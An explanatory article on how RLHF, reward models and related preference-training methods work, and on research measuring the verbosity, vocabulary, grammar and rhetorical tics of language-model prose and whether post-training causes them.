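# Does training on human feedback make language models write worse? Verbosity, verbal tics and the reward models behind them

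## How does human feedback train a model, and what counts as readable prose?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores new answers. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and most leading chat models since have been trained with it or a similar method. Many readers find the prose of these models wordy, inflated and full of verbal tics. RLHF is an obvious possible cause, since it makes whatever people picked in the comparisons more common. Whether it does make the writing worse depends on how each stage of training changes a model's text, and on what critics mean by "worse", because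 people use the word for at least four different complaints.

### From text prediction to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by drawing one token after another. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, using a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Given a question, it continues the document, perhaps with more questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator, an executive order and scraps of calendar text. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from a Llama 3.1 base model, gives the name and the dates of his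 two terms, and stops. The difference comes from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after the base stage. A model that has been through post-training is called an instruct model.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors. The Tülu 3 team used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models. A model can therefore pick up another model's habits at this stage, before anyone has compared any answers.

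Lambert contrasts a plain and an elaborate answer to a question about sleeping better, and a similar pair can illustrate the later stages. Answer A is a single sentence: "Get up at the same time each day, stop drinking coffee after lunch, and keep your bedroom dark and quiet." Answer B has a title, a line stating the goal, two lists under headings, a closing rule that repeats three of the listed tips, and advice to see a doctor if the trouble persists. B's extra length is partly new content and partly formatting and repetition. Suppose that after SFT the model could write either answer but is four times as likely to write A as B.

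### From comparisons to a score

To make preference data, a developer has the model write several answers to a prompt and pays a rater to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers at a time to rank. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two raters agreed on a pair about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that the raters had not written the prompts, and so might misunderstand what the user wanted.

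Rating forms often record how strongly the rater preferred one answer, but developers usually reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected", so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. Meta used the strength of the preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out one number. Its training rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

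$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A to that prompt. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and if A scores 1 and B scores 2, the reward model predicts that raters will pick B 73 per cent of the time. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose B and 1.31 if the rater chose A, so the pairs that the model predicts badly change it most. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

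The data record that the rater chose B, but not why. The reward model can use B's extra advice, headings, confident tone or length to predict the next choice. Its predictions are also not especially accurate. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched 72 per cent of the choices of raters who had supplied their training data, and 70 per cent of the choices of raters who had not. The small drop suggests that the models generalise across those contractors, but it does not show that their scores would match the judgements of people reading for their own purposes.

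### Training against the score

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). While SFT shows the model what to write, reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts and also pushes it away from the poor ones. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, so a high score for B favours its headings and closing rule along with its advice.

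The aim of the training fits in one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over those prompts and the answers the model writes to them, so the first term is the average score. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, averaged over answers the new model writes. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

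*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the raters saw, and the penalty limits how far the language model drifts from such text. Without the penalty, the language model may also produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The problem has an exact solution, already known from earlier work on reinforcement learning:

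$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$\pi^{*}$ is the best possible model by this measure, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. The trained model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to the answer's starting probability times $e$ raised to the power of the reward divided by $\beta$. In the sleep example, A starts out four times as likely as B, and B scores one point more. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies B's probability relative to A's by about 2.7, and A remains more likely. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 7.4, and B becomes nearly twice as likely as A.

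A real training run has limited steps and only approaches this solution, but the formula is still useful for thinking about style. It reweights what the starting model could already write. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its score, and a very rare one needs a high score to become common.

The size of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce models that write differently. A test that checks only which answer a reward model scores higher would miss this difference.

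### Variations on the method

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the reward becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the language model directly. Training on the sleep pair raises the probability of B relative to A. "Preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and their variants.

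Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that rejection sampling typically uses 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

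An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or score answers in place of a person. Judges supply preference data for training and score many public tests of chat models. The judge in one such test, MT-Bench, is instructed to consider "level of detail", among other qualities, without letting length influence its verdict. It is hard to do both when one answer is a sentence long and the other fills a page.

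Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can verify. No such check exists for advice on sleep. If the prompt is to add up the primes below 20, the reward is 1 when the program finds 77 in the answer and 0 when it does not. The wording around the 77 has no effect on the reward, which is relevant to a newer complaint that model prose has become too dense.

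Recent recipes mix all of these. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through large-scale RLVR, then another round of SFT, then a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Developers of the leading commercial models have not published their full procedures, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their preference data now comes from people rather than LLM judges. So the best evidence on causes tends to come from open models, where researchers can compare one stage of training with the next.

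### Four meanings of good prose

Length is the easiest to measure, by counting words or tokens. For example, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied the tendency of reward models to score longer answers higher, using human-rated answers that averaged 169 tokens. But a count doesn't show whether the words were needed. To find padding, a researcher has to compare answers with the same content, or ask what a reader would lose if half the text were cut.

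Preference data record whether people like a style. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which people or an LLM judge pick one model's answer over another's. Arena, a public website, collects such votes from visitors who see two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Each vote combines everything a visitor liked or disliked into a single choice. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters evaluate single answers, giving each a mark from one to seven for overall quality and filling in eleven yes-or-no fields on matters such as invented facts, violent content and failure to follow the instruction. None of these fields concerned clarity or excess length, so a rater who found an answer tiresome could show it only in the overall mark.

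It still matters whether people like a text. Lambert objects to the view that RLHF is "just style transfer" because the way a text presents information is part of how people learn from it. He also suggests that raters and readers may disagree because a longer answer can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging it quickly. Someone who has to act on the answer spends longer with it.

To measure writing quality as skilled writers judge it, researchers can ask editors, novelists or writing teachers to rank texts without knowing who or what produced them, or to edit the texts and record what they cut. An editor might cut the closing rule in answer B because it repeats the list above it, while a hurried rater might welcome it as a summary. Expert judgement is slow and expensive to collect. Experts' tastes also differ, so a result is more convincing when several of them independently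 object to the same passages.

Readability is how easily the intended reader understands a text. Researchers can measure it directly by timing such readers as they read, then giving them questions or a task. For the sleep answers, they could give A to one group of poor sleepers and B to another, and ask a day later what each group had changed. The result depends on the reader, since a page that is easy for a cardiologist may be too hard for a patient. The same people may also vote for the answer that did worse on the test.

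Tests of that kind cost money, so many studies fall back on a formula. The best known is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues fitted in 1975 to the reading-test results of US Navy personnel:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The result is a US school grade level. Answer A, a single sentence of 20 words and 25 syllables, scores 7.0. Splitting it into three sentences, by changing the commas to full stops and dropping one "and", lowers the score to 1.8, though almost anyone who could follow the second version could follow the first. Scores for bulleted lists are even less reliable, because list items often lack full stops and the grade then depends on how the software splits them.

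The formula captures one part of the complaint about model prose, since using long words in place of short ones raises the grade, but it misses most of the rest. Both of its ratios are averages, so printing a paragraph three times leaves the grade unchanged, even though the repetition makes the text wordier. A pet phrase counts the same on its fiftieth appearance as on its first, and an unexplained abbreviation counts as a short, easy word. A figure of speech can also get the same grade as a literal statement. "The pump failed because a seal had cracked" and "The pump did not fail: it chose silence" each have eight words, nine syllables and a grade of 0.8, although only the first explains why the pump failed.

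## Which habits set model prose apart from human prose?

Readability formulas don't measure pet phrases or figures of speech, so researchers count these directly. To show that a habit is characteristic of models, they need to compare the counts with those from human writing of the same kind, ideally on the same subject. Sermons, for example, contain more rhetorical questions than lab reports do, whoever writes them, so a model asked for a sermon should use a few.

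The habits that readers complain about fall into four groups. Suppose someone asks a model to turn a plain fact, "The library reopened in May with longer hours", into a notice.

- Vocabulary: the model overuses certain words. "The reopened library is a vibrant testament to the town's enduring spirit."
- Grammar: the model overuses certain constructions, whatever words fill them. "The reopening of the library took place in May, offering an extension of its hours."
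- Rhetorical figures: the model dresses up a statement that needed no emphasis. "This is not just a library. It is the town's living room."
- Repetition across answers: ten towns ask for such a notice, and eight of them get one that begins "We are thrilled to announce". Each town sees only its own notice and has no reason to object.

### Grammar

The cleanest comparison of grammar comes from Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They collected 12,000 human texts from six genres, including academic writing, fiction, blogs and television scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They had six models continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style and tone, then compared each continuation with the human author's second passage. This design comes close to holding subject, genre and the author's voice constant. The models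 were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruct version.

The researchers described every passage by 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to distinguish kinds of speech and writing. The largest gaps were in ordinary constructions. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, sometimes two in a sentence, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often as the human authors did, and nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", 2.1 times as often. It joined phrases with "and" 1.9 times as often. The style isn't simply bureaucratic, because GPT-4o used the passive without an agent ("the window was broken") only about half as often as people did.

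These features are enough to identify the source of a passage most of the time. A classifier given only the 66 rates assigned each passage to one of seven sources, the human authors or one of the six models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing, and most of its mistakes confused a large model with a smaller one from the same family. It labelled only 4.2 per cent of the model passages as human.

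The Llama 3 base models used the features at close to human rates, while the instruct models made from them differed much more from people. Model size made little difference. A simpler classifier distinguished base-model text from human text only about 75 per cent of the time, against well over 90 per cent for the instruct models. So web text alone doesn't explain the style, and post-training must add to it. The comparison doesn't show which stage is responsible, because Meta's instruct models had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It may also make the base models' writing look slightly more human than it is, since the task was to continue a document, which is what they were trained to do.

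All six models date from 2024. Newer evidence points the same way, although it uses coarser categories. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model had about half as many pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives, compared with essays people wrote alone. Models asked to make only minimal edits to a human essay still cut its pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and raised its adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent, whereas people revising essays typically changed each part of speech by under 5 per cent. A style with many nouns and few pronouns is also dense, which is relevant to the more recent complaints about model prose.

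### Vocabulary

The same parallel texts show which words the models overuse. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its passages. The larger Llama 3 instruct model overused a partly different set of words, led by "unease" at 63 times the human rate. Many of these words would be unremarkable in a novel, but the models also use them in news reports and academic prose.

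The base models had no comparable favorite words. Although the smaller one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, this was largely because a single passage repeated the name 308 times. Some of the instruct models' high ratios were also accidental. "Continuation" ranks high for Llama because it sometimes introduced its answer as a continuation of the text. High ratios for rare words need checking against the text, since a single odd document can produce one.

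Do these words survive when people use models for real work and can edit the result? Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for them in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compare the deaths in a year with the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. For each word they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, the last years before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and extended the trend to 2024:

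$$q_{2024} = p_{2022} + 2\max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\, 0)$$

Here $p$ is the observed share of abstracts containing a word, and $q$ is the expected share. The researchers expected words that were rising before ChatGPT to keep rising and words that were falling to hold steady, which makes the test conservative. They calculated the ratio $p/q$, which picks out rare words, and the gap $p - q$, which picks out common ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which amounts to far more additional papers.

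By the study's thresholds, 454 words were in excess in 2024, compared with 190 at the pandemic peak in 2021. The pandemic's excess words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and new subjects have always brought new nouns into the literature. In 2024, 379 of the excess words were style words such as "showcasing", whose sudden rise a new disease would not explain. Two thirds of these style words were verbs.

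The researchers used the same gaps to estimate how many abstracts a model had worked on. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and models account for the excess, then models worked on at least 5.2 per cent of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a list gives a higher estimate. A list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave an excess of 13.4 points, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. The average, 13.5 per cent, is their lower bound for 2024, or some 200,000 papers a year. The true share could be higher because a model can edit an abstract without leaving any of the listed words in it.

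The bound assumes that the extra words came directly from models, but some writers may have picked up "crucial" and "notably" from reading model-edited papers. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect to be much smaller and slower. Their estimates ranged from about 5 per cent for abstracts from Britain and Australia to about 20 per cent for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. Authors in the second group may use models more, or native English speakers may be quicker to delete these words. The models' habits are probably stronger than the published abstracts suggest, since every author could take the words out.

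Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracked a list of words that AI favors, including "pivotal", "vibrant" and "underscore", across 490,000 English-language web pages and found them more common since ChatGPT's release.

### "Not X but Y"

The library example rejects one description to replace it with a grander one, a figure called epanorthosis that Roman orators used deliberately. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tried to measure whether models overuse it and by how much. He had three sizes of Anthropic's Claude write short texts in several genres from neutral prompts. He cut these and a set of human texts into windows of a few hundred words and counted three forms of the figure: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the version split over two sentences. His Epanorthosis Index for a genre is the model's rate divided by the human rate, so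 1 means the model uses the figure as often as people do.

| Genre | Human rate per 10,000 words | Claude rate | Index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
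| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if it made no difference who wrote the windows. The results for oratory and for informal answers each meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither meets the threshold of about 0.007 set by a strict correction for seven tests. Without a correction, seven independent tests at 0.05 have about a 30 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. Boggia calls the two results suggestive.

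The gap in the oratory comparison might also reflect the age of the speeches as much as whether a person or a model wrote them, because the 19 human windows come from speakers who include Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt.

A much larger share of the hits from Boggia's detector also appear to be false in human text than in model text. When Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version by hand, 82 per cent of its hits in model text were genuine, but only 17 per cent of its hits in human text were. Nobody has checked the English version in this way. If it had the same error rates, the true human rate in informal answers would be about 1.4 per 10,000 words and Claude's about 1.1, leaving almost no shortfall. The excess in oratory would grow to about elevenfold. These numbers should not be treated as estimates, because they rely on error rates from another language and ignore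 cases the detector missed, but they show how heavily the index depends on the detector.

Larger studies suggest that the habit of drawing contrasts takes different forms in different kinds of writing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, "X, not Y" from 0.05 to 0.20, and "not X but Y" only from 0.10 to 0.13. "Instead of" became rarer, so the increase did not extend to every kind of contrast.

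Many of those authors presumably wrote with a model's help, but nobody knows which ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore also had OpenAI models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words in its first drafts, compared with 0.11 times in the original papers. GPT-4o, given the same task, used it 0.08 times, though it wrote much shorter papers. So this tic seems to have entered OpenAI's models after GPT-4o.

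A high count of "not X, but Y" contrasts doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) addressed this for the Mandarin equivalent in *Not X, but When*. Their example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", helps a user who has just bought a faster processor and seen no improvement. The first half is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the processor, because it corrects a mistake that no one made.

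Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as the human reference texts did. Of the models' 307 uses, 52.8 per cent were correct but unneeded and only 1.3 per cent were wrong. A third of the 33 human uses were correct but unneeded. The exact shares are uncertain because the human texts answered different prompts and a Claude model assigned the labels, which were then audited. The distinction between unneeded and wrong is still useful, because a model can overuse the construction without saying anything false.

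### Repetition across answers

A single answer can't reveal what a model does every time. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh designed a benchmark around this problem, named after "slop", the readers' word for stiff and repetitive AI prose. For *SlopBench* (2026) they wrote 112 tasks in four genres, such as declining a discount by email or announcing a delay in a workplace chat, and gave each task to eighteen models up to ten times. That produced 19,928 texts, which they scored from 0 to 100 on four counts:

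- how far the texts ran over the length the task asked for;
- how often a model's answers to the same task began with the same five words;
- how much less its paragraphs varied in length than those in human writing;
- how often it used sixteen stock constructions, compared with human texts from before ChatGPT.

The models differ most in how often they repeat their openings. Mistral Large scored 91.2, which means that on average about nine in ten of its answers to a task shared their first five words. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lowest, at 24.8, or about one answer in three. Greetings explain little of this repetition, since Mistral Large still scored 90.0 with salutations and headings removed. But the benchmark has no human score for comparison, and a person who had to write the same thank-you note ten times might also settle on one opening.

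The models kept to length limits better than chatbots' reputation for verbosity would suggest. Every model's median answer stayed within the limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst length score, mainly because it gave three replies of more than 2,000 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. But these tasks all specified a length, so the scores are weak evidence of how much a model writes when the user doesn't specify one.

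Roongta and colleagues ranked the models by a score that combines the four counts, giving most weight to length and openings. A higher score means more slop. Scores are best compared within a column because not all four counts work in every genre.

| Model | Overall | Email | Essays | Workplace chat | Social posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 40.6 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 32.1 | 47.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6 | 43.4 | 32.1 | 27.0 | 39.8 |
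| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 33.6 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 13.5 | 40.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 23.1 | 35.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 23.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1 | 26.9 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 24.6 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has the best overall score without coming first in any genre. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the best score of all eighteen models in email and chat but the second worst in social posts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads in essays and does poorly in email. The overall ranking for slop also depends on the weights. When the researchers redrew them at random 500 times, Mistral Large came last in 97 per cent of the draws and Kimi K2.6 came first in 58 per cent, but no draw reproduced the whole order. The ranking is therefore informative only at its two ends, and even first place is uncertain.

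Outside checks did not confirm the ranking either. Visitors to a public website compared pairs of texts, but their votes were too few and too noisy to be conclusive. The commercial detector Pangram labelled all 18 texts in a small sample as entirely AI-generated, which identified them correctly but gave no basis for ranking their quality. All three researchers work for Slashy, a company that sells an AI email client and chooses among such models. They disclose this and have published the texts and the scoring code.

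One of their failed measures, how far a text runs before it starts reusing words, bears on the common complaint that models have a poor vocabulary. Every model did better than the human texts in every genre, though part of the gap may come from the human messages being short. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports the opposite result for whole collections of text. People used more distinct words and more varied phrases, while the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times, against 870 in the human collection. Both results can be true, because a model can vary its words within each answer and use much the same words in the next one.

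Different models may also converge on the same ideas. A Substack post by sharmaashish, *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*, describes the 2025 study "Artificial Hivemind", in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors for time and nearly all the answers fell into two groups. People who write with models seem to pick up some of this sameness. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that texts on online platforms became more alike in complexity after ChatGPT's launch, and that models asked to polish human drafts had a similar effect.

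### Which habits are well established?

Some of the most famous signs of model prose turn out to be poor indicators when counted. In SlopBench, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "do not hesitate" no more often than people did in any genre. It overused groups of three only in social posts, and "not X but Y" only in essays. The em dash was the only sign that every model overused in every genre. The word list from 2024 may be out of date because developers and users learned to watch for it, or models may have little reason to use words like "tapestry" in emails and chat messages.

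The grammatical differences have the best support, because they come from matched passages and appear in instruct models from two developers. The evidence on the vocabulary of the 2024 models is nearly as strong, since laboratory texts and millions of published abstracts show the same pattern. Among the rhetorical figures, the evidence is good for "rather than" in academic English and for the Mandarin construction, but weak for Boggia's contrast between oratory and informal answers. Repeated openings are easy to count, but the counts still need a human comparison. The evidence for paragraphs of even length and groups of three is closer to anecdote, because the counts separate model from human prose in only some genres or give conflicting results.

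## Does preference training cause these habits, or does it inherit them?

The gap that Reinhart and colleagues found between base and instruct models could come from SFT, from preference training or from both. A model can pick up a habit in SFT by imitating answers that contain it, or in preference training because raters chose such answers. The base model may also have learned the habit from the web, in which case later training only makes it more frequent. All three explanations can be true at once.

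A clean test would be to train two copies of one SFT model on preference data that differ only in how often the chosen answers contain the habit. Peng and colleagues propose this experiment for the Mandarin "not X, but Y", with several runs to rule out chance, but they did not carry it out. The available evidence is less direct. Some researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training, which shows when a habit appears. Others ask people to choose between texts with and without the habit, which shows whether raters would reward it. Many explanations rest on neither kind of evidence. For example, Boggia suggests that preference tuning increases the use of "not X but Y" in English, but he says that he inferred this from a study of single words and did not compare with a base model.

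### Words that appear after post-training

Researchers have studied single words most closely. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, picked 21 words, such as "delves" and "intricate", that GPT-3.5 overused and that had spread through PubMed abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. They found these words far less often in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in GPT-3.5's writing. This makes it less likely that the model was simply reproducing its training data, although OpenAI has not published that data.

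They also compared Llama 2 before and after post-training by measuring how well each version predicted abstracts written by people and abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. The two sets were about equally predictable for the base model, with entropies of 1.62 and 1.63 per word (lower means more predictable). For the chat model, the GPT-3.5 versions were clearly more predictable, at 0.89 against 1.05 for the human ones. Post-training had apparently moved Llama towards GPT-3.5's style, but the measure covers the whole text, so it can't show that the 21 words were responsible for the change.

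Their online experiment was inconclusive. They showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. Across 607 usable ratings, participants slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with ChatGPT. The design also favored the versions without the words, because the researchers had told GPT-3.5 to use words such as "surpasses" whether or not they suited the abstract.

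Juzek and Ward's second study, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), started from words that a model generated freely. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had the Base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and chatty comments. That left more than two million words from each version.

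| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million means one or two uses in the whole Base collection, so the 84-fold rise of "nuanced" is only a rough figure. But Instruct used the word about a hundred times, which is hard to explain by chance. The rise of "radar" reflects subject matter rather than style, because several of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept to the subject while Base did not. Such cases seem to be rare. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the scientists had in the real second halves.

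Juzek and Ward think preference training, which for Llama 3 meant DPO, is the most plausible cause of the overused words. But Meta also gave Llama 3 Instruct supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training in using software tools. They reply that nobody has linked these other steps to overused words. That is a weak reason to rule out supervised fine-tuning, because a model that learns to imitate a set of answers will imitate their vocabulary too.

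### Would raters reward these words?

If preference training spread these words, raters should tend to choose answers that contain them. To test this, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and had Llama Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept only abstracts of 90 to 110 words, and dropped any containing one of the 21 words from their first study. They then scored the remaining 8,710 by how far their vocabulary leaned towards Instruct's:

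$$s(T) = \sum_{w \in T} \frac{f_I(w) - f_B(w)}{10\, f_B(w)}$$

The sum covers the words in text $T$ whose rates rose significantly from Base to Instruct, and $f_B(w)$ and $f_I(w)$ are a word's rates in those two versions. One "nuanced" adds 8.3 points and one "underscore" adds 2.8. For 30 of the topics, the researchers paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, so a typical pair might differ by only two or three high-scoring words.

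AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there from countries where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa. After exclusions, 52.4 per cent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the version with more of the marked words.

Their main test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent of one another. In fact each participant rated up to 20 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. If one abstract happened to have a clearer opening, all 135 ratings of that pair would lean the same way for a reason unrelated to the marked words. The researchers therefore also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It puts the preference at 0.524 and gives a z-value of 33.2, which looks overwhelming. However, this z-value tests whether the preference differs from zero, and zero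 would mean that nobody ever picked the high-scoring version. The natural comparison is with 0.5, an even split:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.524}{33.2} \approx 0.0158, \qquad z = \frac{0.524 - 0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5$$

A z-value of 1.5 gives a p-value of about 0.13, and the 95 per cent interval for the preference runs from 49 to 55 per cent. The result is compatible with a small preference for the words or with none. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 pairs, so a repeat would gain more from extra pairs than from extra participants.

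Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, 158 of them for failing attention checks, and note that other online studies have had similar losses. Removing people who click at random makes the data cleaner, but it may also have removed raters whose behavior is relevant. One possibility the researchers raise is that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, and the checks may have excluded many of those raters.

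The results for "nuanced" do not fit the hypothesis well. Its use rose more steeply between Base and Instruct than that of any other word, yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after seeing the data, and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had in their first study. If so, people who rated answers before these words became notorious might have judged them differently, and no later experiment can recover their judgements.

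### Did the words come from the raters' dialects?

A popular explanation for "delve" is that the word is more common in the English of the people who do this work, for example in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward trace the idea to a 2024 *Guardian* article by Alex Hern. These workers could pass on their vocabulary by preferring answers that sound natural to them, or more directly by writing example answers for SFT.

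Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which collects samples from many countries, and found no sign that their 21 words were especially common in any one variety. This check is weak because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "delve" appeared 0.6 times per million words. If it is similarly rare in general English, it would appear about once in a national sample, and only a handful of times even in a variety that used it five times as often. The result is therefore evidence against a very large difference between dialects, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

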